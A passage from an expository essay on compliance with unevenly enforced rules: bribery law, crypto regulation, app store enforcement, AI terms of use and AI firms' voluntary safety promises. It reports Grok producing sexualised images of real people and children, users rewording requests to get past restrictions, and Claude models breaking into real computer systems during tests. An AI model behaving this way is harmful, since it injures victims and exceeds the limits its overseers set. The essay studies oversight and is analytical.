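Some American companies seem to have responded to the law anyway. In *Forbidden Payment* (1995), the economist James Hines found that American business activity declined after 1977 in countries where bribery was common. He concluded that the law had weakened American companies' competitive position without doing much to reduce bribery. This resembles Bhattacharya and Daouk's prediction that those who obey a law lose to those who don't, since many foreign rivals faced no such law. Germany, for example, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income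 until the late 1990s. But the economist Shang-Jin Wei found in 2000 that American investors were not necessarily more averse to corrupt countries than investors from other wealthy countries.

Enforcement increased sharply in the 2000s. In 2008, Siemens, a German company with shares listed in New York, agreed to pay American authorities $800 million. Companies hired compliance staff, investigated their own foreign offices and reported violations in the hope of lenient treatment. Walmart spent more than $900 million on its investigation and compliance program before settling for $282 million in 2019. Companies became more certain that they would be punished for violations but not much more certain what counted as one, because they usually settled and courts had few chances to clarify the law.

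On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new foreign bribery investigations for 180 days, with room for exceptions, and to review existing ones. He argued that enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage. In April, the department dropped a case against two former executives of the technology company Cognizant shortly before their trial. In June, it issued guidelines that allowed new cases but prioritized bribery that involved criminal cartels, harmed identifiable American competitors or threatened national security.

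Enforcement then resumed on a smaller scale. In August 2025, the department declined to prosecute the insurer Liberty Mutual, which had reported bribery by its Indian subsidiary and agreed to give up about $4.7 million in profits. In November, a Guatemalan telecoms company owned by Millicom agreed to pay $118 million.

Law firms generally advised clients to keep their anti-bribery programs during the pause. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring a bribery charge, so a later administration could prosecute a bribe paid in 2025. Companies operating in Britain or France could also face charges there. A company that followed this advice was complying because of what a future official might do. It's too early to know how many companies followed the advice, or whether bribery increased, because bribes usually take years to come to light.

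### Crypto: the same law under two administrations

A company that sells securities, such as shares, has to register them with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. Whether a digital token counts as a security often depends on whether people are investing money in a common enterprise and expecting profits from the efforts of others, a broad test that the Supreme Court set out in 1946. Cryptocurrency companies accused the SEC of "regulation by enforcement", meaning that it explained how the test applied to tokens by suing people instead of writing rules. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, replied that the law was clear and that many companies were choosing to ignore it.

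Companies in similar positions responded differently, as one would expect if they were guessing. In February 2023, the exchange Kraken paid $30 million to settle SEC charges over staking, a service that pays customers for locking up their tokens to help run a network. Kraken also stopped offering staking to Americans. Its competitor Coinbase kept its staking service, and the SEC sued it that June. The trading app Robinhood then dropped three tokens that the SEC had described as securities in its lawsuits, while Coinbase continued to list them. These choices could also reflect differences in how much risk each company would accept, as in models of uncertain legal standards, where some firms become cautious and others stop trying to comply.

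Court rulings settled some of the doubt. Coinbase suspended trading in XRP, a token linked to the company Ripple, after the SEC sued Ripple in December 2020. It restored trading in July 2023, on the day a federal judge ruled that Ripple's sales of XRP on public exchanges were not sales of securities. But the judge also ruled that Ripple's direct sales to institutions were sales of securities, and in March 2024 another judge allowed most of the SEC's case against Coinbase to go ahead.

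Companies also reacted to politics before any rule changed. Robinhood brought back two of the three tokens in November 2024, a week after Trump won the election. Kraken resumed staking in most American states in January 2025. Over the next four months the SEC, under new leadership, dropped its cases against Coinbase, Kraken and Binance. It said it dismissed the Coinbase case to help reform its approach to crypto, not because of any view on the merits.

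This made enforcement less likely but left much of the legal question open. Congress dealt with part of it in July 2025 by passing the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value. In a November speech, Paul Atkins, the new SEC chair, said he believed most tokens then trading were not themselves securities. But a speech doesn't bind a court or a later chair, so companies that relied on it still faced some legal risk.

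They also faced other enforcers. In April 2025, two months after the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, Oregon's attorney general sued the company under state securities law for selling unregistered securities.

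## How do developers respond to platform rules that are enforced unevenly?

Private companies also write rules for other companies. Apple and Google, for example, decide which apps appear in their stores, and Facebook decides how much user data outside apps can access. These platforms check and punish software companies far more often than governments do, but they leave many of their written rules unenforced.

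### How a platform differs from a state

A platform writes the rules, looks for breaches, judges them and imposes the penalties. It can remove an app immediately without going to court, and the developer has to appeal to the company that removed it. Apple reported that in 2022 it removed about 186,000 apps, received about 18,400 appeals and restored 616 apps. The small number of restored apps could mean that appeals are futile or that most removals were justified.

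Becker's theory suggests that a platform's power to remove apps should produce a lot of compliance. Removal takes little effort but can end a small developer's business, so even a low chance of it should be enough to make that developer obey.

Platforms have reasons not to enforce their rules, though. Removing a popular app annoys Apple's and Google's customers and costs the companies revenue, because they take up to 30% of what users pay inside apps. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* describes a suspicion, raised earlier about Meta's apps, that the stores are lenient with rich companies that have large audiences.

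The platform's reading of its own rules is also usually final. Apple has long warned in its guidelines that it will reject apps that go "over the line", which it describes by quoting a Supreme Court justice: "I'll know it when I see it." Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, point out that Apple defines tracking as linking data from different companies, which leaves out much of its own advertising business. Governments can intervene, but they don't always succeed. When the Dutch competition authority demanded changes to the App Store in January 2022, Apple made only some of them and chose to pay a penalty of €5 million a week, capped at €50 million.

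### Facebook before and after Cambridge Analytica

Until 2015, an app on Facebook could collect information about a user's friends as well as the user. Facebook banned developers from selling this data or passing it to data brokers, but did little to check whether they complied. About 300,000 people installed one such app, a personality quiz by the researcher Aleksandr Kogan. Facebook later estimated that data on up to 87 million people might have reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

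Facebook learned from a newspaper in December 2015 that data from a quiz had been transferred to Cambridge Analytica. It removed the quiz and asked those involved to certify that they had deleted the data, but it did not suspend Cambridge Analytica until March 2018, just before further press reports. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, alleged that Facebook had given developers access without screening them and had often decided whether to enforce its policies based on whether it was profiting from the developer. Facebook paid $5 billion to settle the case.

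The most effective change may have come before the scandal. In 2014, Facebook announced that apps would lose access to most data about users' friends, and it applied this to existing apps the following year. After that, developers could no longer obtain new data of this kind to misuse. After the scandal, Facebook also investigated older apps, and by September 2019 it had suspended tens of thousands of them, linked to about 400 developers. Many of these apps had never been released to the public, so the total is a poor measure of how many developers had broken the rules. The suspensions also couldn't retrieve data that had already left Facebook.

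### Rules that software can enforce and rules that it can't

Google's store had a similar problem with children's apps. American law requires parental consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13, and Google required developers in its family program to comply. Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, ran 5,855 of the most popular free children's apps and recorded what data they sent. They found that a majority were potentially breaking the law, and that about 39% also appeared to disregard contract terms meant to protect children's privacy. They saw little or no sign that Google was enforcing its requirements.

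Most of the potential violations came from third-party code that developers add to their apps for purposes such as advertising. Developers don't always know what this code collects, so the results don't show that most of them chose to break the rules because they expected to get away with it.

Apple's privacy rules allow a better comparison because Apple introduced several around the same time and enforced them differently. From December 2020, developers had to fill in a privacy label describing the data their apps collect. From April 2021, they also had to ask users' permission before tracking them. Kollnig and colleagues compared old and updated versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from the British App Store.

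| What Apple required | How Apple enforced it | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the phone's advertising identifier without permission | The phone's software blocked access | 26% of the old versions sent the identifier to others, and none of the updated ones did |
| No identifying a phone from its other characteristics | Apple had to detect breaches | Nine apps used an identifier that appeared to work this way |
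| A truthful privacy label | Developers described their own apps | Of the apps that declared no data collection, 80% contained tracking code and 69% contacted a tracking company when first opened |

The researchers had set the second phone to refuse tracking, so the first result shows that the block worked when users refused. But developers kept about as much tracking code in their apps, which contained an average of 3.7 pieces before the change and 3.6 after it.

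In November 2021, the researchers told Apple about the nine apps. When they checked again in February, some apps in their follow-up were still fetching the identifier, while others had started encrypting the data they exchanged. The encryption hid the exchange from outsiders, and the tracking seemed to continue. (A small test on newer iPhone software did not detect it.)

A larger study, *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store*, suggests how the labels became a formality. Balash and colleagues followed more than 1.6 million apps from July 2021 to October 2022. Apple required a label when a developer submitted a new app or an update, and most of the growth in labels came from new apps. About 42% of labeled apps had a label stating that they collected no data, and developers almost never changed a label after choosing it. The researchers did not inspect the apps, but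 they thought it likely that many developers had picked the easiest answer because they had to pick something. Apple could automatically check that a label existed, and developers complied with that requirement.

### How developers deal with app review

Apple and Google review apps before admitting them to their stores, so developers learn the rules partly from which apps are approved. In 2024, Apple rejected about 1.9 million of 7.7 million submissions.

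*Platform Privacies* (Greene and Shilton, 2018) examines how developers discussed privacy on two online forums. On the iPhone forum, the meaning of "privacy" shifted as developers tried to work out what Apple wanted. Android developers, who faced a less restrictive gatekeeper, were more likely to discuss privacy as features that protect users from companies, including Google.

*Developers Say the Darnedest Things* (Alomar and Egelman, 2022) surveyed 127 developers of children's apps and interviewed 27. Most relied on the stores to identify privacy problems. Smaller developers tended to assume that their apps complied with the law as long as no store had rejected them. This may help explain the violations in Google's store. A store that approves an app without checking its data collection can leave the developer more confident than no review would.

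An app's approval also doesn't reliably show that it follows the platform's rules. In June 2020, Apple approved HEY, an email app whose maker sold subscriptions on its website and so paid Apple no commission. Apple then rejected a bug-fix update and told the company to sell subscriptions in the app. The company complained publicly that Apple let other apps sell subscriptions only on their websites. Apple accepted a compromise in which the app offered temporary free accounts, and announced that it would no longer delay bug fixes over most rule violations.

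Stories like this show that developers copy earlier approvals, redesign features and lose time to unexpected rejections, but they don't show how often this happens. They come mostly from developers who were rejected and could attract attention. A developer who drops an idea for fear of rejection usually leaves no record of it. Apple says it reviews 90% of submissions within 24 hours, so the longest delays probably come from repeated rejections rather than waiting for a first answer.

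### How the app stores handled Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. Grok often complied, even when the photographs showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

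*Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, an investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, quotes the rules both stores already had against such apps. Google banned apps that "claim to undress people", even as a prank. Apple prohibited "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" or "just plain creepy". Google's wording is close to what Kaplow calls a rule, while Apple's is closer to a standard.

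The difference in wording did not seem to matter. In January 2026, the group found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that had passed review even though they could digitally undress women or put them in minimal clothing. After the group and the broadcaster CNBC contacted the companies, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google removed 31. Precise wording helps developers who want to comply but does little to deter those who expect no one to check.

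Apple dealt with Grok more gently and in private. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter that Apple sent to three senators on January 30. According to the letter, Apple took the following steps:

1. It found that both X and Grok violated its guidelines and asked their developers for a plan to moderate content.
2. It rejected an update from xAI because the changes "didn't go far enough".
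3. It reviewed new versions and decided that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not.
4. It rejected Grok's new version and warned that it could remove the app.
5. It approved a later version that it considered much better.

Apple's approach is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. Rejecting an update gave Apple a penalty short of removal, although the existing app stayed on sale in the meantime. The approach may have worked. When the Tech Transparency Project tested Grok's iPhone and Android apps that spring, both refused to undress women in photographs. But xAI was also under pressure from regulators in Britain, the EU and California, which had opened investigations, and from Indonesia, which had blocked Grok. NBC News also found that users could get around some of the early restrictions by rewording their requests.

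Because Apple kept its threat secret, other developers couldn't learn from it the way paper mills learned from fines on their neighbors. Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* reports a second test, in April, of the top results for search terms such as "undress". In that test, 18 of 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could show women undressed or scantily clad. The searches targeted such apps, so these proportions don't apply to the stores as a whole, and they aren't comparable with January's totals.

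In the April test, two apps that had been caught producing nude images in January went no further than bikinis. The watchdog thought this still broke Google's rule against degrading or objectifying people, but the maker of Kindroid, a companion chatbot, argued that swimwear isn't sexual content. A lawyer for Reface, a face-swapping app, defended its bikini templates as entertainment and said Google had investigated the app after the January report and found it complied with all of the store's policies. Developers appear to have restricted their apps about as much as they thought the stores would insist on.

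Outside pressure continued to drive enforcement:

- In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, as Tate (2026) reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. Apple then removed several apps, according to Pal (2026), in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*.
- In October, Apple tightened its written rule on AI-generated intimate images, as Moon (2026) reported in *Apple updates App Store rules*.
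- Two days after that report, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) listed 135 apps available to test accounts for a 13-year-old. Apps that the stores had removed still worked on the test phones.
- In December, Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, cited an investigation by the magazine *Wired* that had found more than 400 apps capable of making sexual deepfakes.

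These searches used different methods, so they can't show whether the number of such apps rose or fell. But they suggest that an app's chance of removal depended heavily on whether an outsider had put it on a list. The stores could also act quickly when they wanted to. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* contrasts the stores' treatment of Grok with their quick removal of apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

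### The European investigation of X

X is also subject to the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok in January 2026 and had not announced a decision by early December.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three yearly risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built the chatbot into its service. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X seems to have met the reporting requirement only formally. It might argue that the law did not clearly require it to cover a chatbot, and Vergnolle wants the Commission to define which connected systems a platform must assess. Until it does, platforms can reduce their duties by defining their own services narrowly.

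An earlier case suggests that X responds to an actual penalty, at least in part. In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmarks could mislead users. This was the first fine under the Act. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that in July the EU accepted X's proposals to correct the violations. X was also asking a court to annul the fine, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported in September that the US government had applied to support the challenge.

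Europe has added another rule to the AI Act, which from December 2, 2026 bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Vergnolle asks whether Europe would do better to enforce the rules it already has. That is a reasonable question for Grok on X. But the new ban can cover the maker of a small undressing app, which the Digital Services Act's risk duties don't directly cover because they apply to very large platforms.

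### AI companies as rule-makers

xAI had a rule against these images too. It told NBC News that it "strictly prohibits" people from using its tools to undress anyone. Yet in the April test, an iPhone app called Uncensored AI, which relied on Grok, produced a topless image from an ordinary photograph. The app's developer said he hadn't known that Grok could do this, and he tightened its settings. Apple's threat had concerned xAI's own app, and similar safeguards had evidently not reached every app built on the same model.

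Most AI companies publish usage policies that ban activities such as fraud, disinformation and using a model's output to train a competitor. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that users regularly broke these terms but that no model's creator had gone to court for damages or an order to stop them. Companies had suspended some accounts. (Microsoft did sue in December 2024, but against people who had allegedly used stolen credentials to enter its AI service.)

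Henderson and Lemley think that most such lawsuits would struggle under American law, for several reasons:

- A license normally works by withholding permission to use copyrighted material, but copyright probably does not protect a model's output or its weights.
- A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a user posts a model's output online, a competitor can train on it without having promised anything.
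- Some courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free to copy.
- Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021, breaking a website's terms has not been enough to violate the main federal law against hacking.

Companies also have a tactical reason not to sue. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms may have forbidden it, so a ruling that such terms are binding could be used against them.

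The company's power to enforce its terms therefore depends on how it distributes the model. It can close the accounts of users who reach the model through its servers, much as Apple can remove an app, but it has no equivalent once it publishes the weights. Closing accounts is also less effective when users can open new ones. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had broken its terms by using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

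Unenforced terms can still affect people who take them seriously. Henderson and Lemley describe a report that a prominent researcher left Google because he believed it had trained a model on a competitor's output, which Google denied. They also warn that terms may discourage honest safety research. In 2024, Meta's terms for its Llama 3.2 models banned users from deliberately getting around safeguards, with no exception for researchers testing them. If Henderson and Lemley are right, unenforced terms restrain mainly honest people, as Bhattacharya and Daouk argue about insider trading. But the evidence consists of researchers' complaints and individual cases, and nobody has measured how much research the terms prevent.

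Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI and found that their restrictions differed substantially in strictness and detail, so a security researcher could run the same experiment on two models and break the rules of only one. Henderson and Lemley found that some companies' models gave medical, legal and financial advice even when their terms prohibited that use. A user who sees this has little reason to think the company takes the rule seriously.

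Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce terms against competitors sooner than terms against harmful use, because competition threatens their revenue. They would rather have legislators ban harmful uses directly. California's AI Transparency Act instead relies partly on private license terms. It requires large AI providers to make licensees preserve hidden labels in generated content, and to revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled them. Revoking a license may have no effect if the license is not legally enforceable.

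Another response is to discourage companies from writing unenforceable terms. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses penalties for the cumulative use of such terms. This could protect researchers and small businesses from empty threats. But when nobody knows which terms a court would uphold, companies might also drop some useful warnings about dangerous uses.

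## Have AI companies kept safety promises that no one could enforce?

AI companies have also written rules for themselves, such as promises to test models before release and protect model weights from theft. Before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, these promises were mostly voluntary, and no American regulator could fine a developer simply for breaking its own safety framework. Researchers have measured the results of self-regulation in other industries that tried it decades earlier.

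### Chemical companies that policed themselves

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The most damaging event was a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. In 1989, the industry's American trade association responded with a program called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The program listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program, but it had never done so.

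King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They collected emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 American chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than nonmembers. When King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about claiming that the program did harm. But none of their tests showed that it helped. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry improved faster.

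Members might have looked worse because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study also covered only toxic emissions, so it could have missed other improvements, such as in worker safety. Still, King and Lenox's explanation is plausible. Membership made companies look alike to outsiders, so a heavy polluter could join, benefit from the program's good name and put less effort into cutting pollution. The association was also trying to protect the industry's reputation, which it could do by changing public opinion as well as by reducing pollution.

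Self-regulation seems to have worked better in American nuclear power. The industry's own safety body inspected plants and twice gave its assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need informed outsiders who can impose penalties. The chemical industry later moved in that direction. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply to the study, in which it said it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification.

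### When companies follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when a promise to self-regulate leads to better compliance. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of penalties or if they had poor compliance records.

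The first two results may seem to conflict, since surveillance matters partly because it can lead to a penalty. One possible explanation is that a company that promises under threat may mainly want the threat to go away. A company that volunteers is more likely to mean it, and surveillance then gives it a reason to keep the promise. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a company's willingness to comply but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

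The wording of a promise matters too. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, a 1992 article on American civil rights law, the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that vague laws let organizations decide what counts as compliance. Civil rights law banned employment discrimination without defining it clearly, focused on procedures more than results, and had weak enforcement. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination policies. These were visible signs of effort, but an employer could have them without hiring or promoting anyone differently.

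Edelman thought such structures could have real effects, because the staff of an equal opportunity office, for example, may come to believe in its purpose and push for change. An AI company's safety team could do the same, so a framework that starts as a public relations document may gain supporters inside the company who object when managers ignore it.

### Scores on the White House commitments

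In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and guarding model weights. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The promises came with no penalty for violations and no system for checking compliance, so they lacked the surveillance that Short and Toffel found helpful.

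Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on the eight promises, which they split into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company paid outsiders for finding flaws in its AI systems. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

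The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Scores also varied widely between promises.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
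| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for the last promise because it scores Palantir zero in one part and gives it full marks in another. The top score is also misleading, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received those points automatically. The other half averaged 84%.

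Companies scored highest on promises that suited their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell them, but only five published safety evaluations that earned credit. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership may have helped, but the members also had more money, more powerful models and more journalists watching them.

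These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight promises was about reporting to the public, so a company could have kept the others without saying so. Security is the hardest to judge from disclosures, because describing how a company protects its model weights may help someone steal them. A point also didn't guarantee good conduct. Meta earned one for protecting children through its work with two child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

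The study doesn't show how the companies would have scored in 2022, so it can't separate what they did because of the promises from what they would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report on each promise within about six months and explain what they had changed.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific set of promises. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each company had to state in its framework what level of risk would be intolerable and what it would do to stay below that level.

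By March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had counted published frameworks from 10 of the original 16 companies.

| When the first framework appeared | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (May 2024) |
| Between the summits | Naver (June 2024) |
| Around the Paris deadline, in February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (draft only) |
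| Not in METR's count by March 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The dates suggest the promise had an effect. Six companies published frameworks in the same month, as the deadline arrived, and it is hard to think of another reason for them all to do so then. But the three companies with the most advanced models already had frameworks or were about to publish one, so the promise changed least at the companies whose models probably posed the greatest risks.

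xAI's draft applied only to future models, and the company said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the new version in August 2025. No penalty followed, although the delay attracted some bad press.

### Late reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety promises it had made in Seoul, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

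In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI also released Grok 4 without a report in July, then published one in August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had done at least some of the safety work but hadn't published a report on it when it released Grok 4.

It is hard to tell whether any of these companies broke a promise. The White House commitments originally covered only models more powerful than any then available, and a later version covered models more powerful than a company's own best one. Companies can therefore say that they never promised anything about a cheaper or slightly weaker model. They can also call a model experimental while millions of people use it. Edelman's argument predicts this behavior, since the companies decide what the words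 mean.

Outsiders may be unable to check even a precise promise. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Only OpenAI's staff could see how much the team received. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups.

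### Promises that companies rewrote

A developer that no longer wants to keep a promise can change it. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much OpenAI could reduce it alone. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

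Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, already contained a similar clause before OpenAI's revision. Such a clause makes sense for one company, but if every developer has one, the least careful developer can loosen everyone's promises with a single release. The clause also makes a promise harder for outsiders to evaluate, because a company that lowers its safeguards can say the promise allowed it.

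The Responsible Scaling Policy has gone through several versions:

1. The first, in September 2023, said that Anthropic would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.
2. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered some threats from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard.
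3. In February 2026, the third major version dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic would now consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought that the risk of catastrophe was significant.
4. By August 2026, Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, as well as its rules on redacting and reviewing risk reports, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

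Anthropic gave several reasons for the February change. If it stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It had hoped its policy would encourage governments to act, but they had moved slowly. It was also harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and one company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures alone.

These are serious arguments, especially the first. But competitive pressure already existed in 2023, and a promise to pause was valuable because it would hold even when pausing became commercially damaging. A safety promise that lasts only until a rival catches up gives the public little protection.

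The new version also added duties to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, which Anthropic treats as public targets and not as firm commitments. One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that matched the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic judged the result itself, but the page preserves the goal's original wording and deadline, so readers can see whether either changed.

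### What outside ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies, including Meta and xAI, a D or D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe.

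The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academics, scores how much developers reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed some of the questions, so a harder test may explain part of the drop. A company can be open about its data and products without explaining what it would do if a model became dangerous. IBM, for example, had the highest score in 2025, at 95, but was missing from METR's March 2025 count of safety frameworks.

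Both ratings depend largely on what companies choose to disclose, so neither can establish whether engineers follow a framework.

### What METR could see inside Anthropic

Some outsiders now see more of AI companies' safety work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes, and rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report together with a review by METR. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of similar risks, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026).

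In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company hadn't intended. The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

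Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a problem for every rating based on public documents, because the public version of a report can be more reassuring than the full one.

The review had limits too. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing or removed any part of the text. To its credit, it let the criticism appear in full, but a company hiding something worse could have used the same power to suppress it.

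In November, Anthropic redacted material from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the redactions covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions existed, so readers know that important evidence is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

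A company's promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a threshold the company has set depends on the test for that threshold, and even reviewers with good access may not be able to settle whether a model has reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In June, METR (2026) had tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do without more difficult ones.

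### Did the promises change conduct?

In 2022, no AI developer had published a framework for handling severe risks. By 2026, all the leading American developers had one, and several allowed outsiders to examine their work. This is a real change, though some of it is only in documents.

There is evidence that companies changed their practices as well as their documents. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, so it added the filters and security measures that its framework required. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as a high biological risk under its own framework and added similar safeguards. These safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate users. Both companies might have added them without a framework, but the frameworks made them decide beforehand what would count as dangerous.

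Outside reviews have also led companies to correct themselves. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, mistakenly left connected to the internet, had broken into real computer systems during security tests. While collecting transcripts to share with METR in August, Anthropic came across some that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

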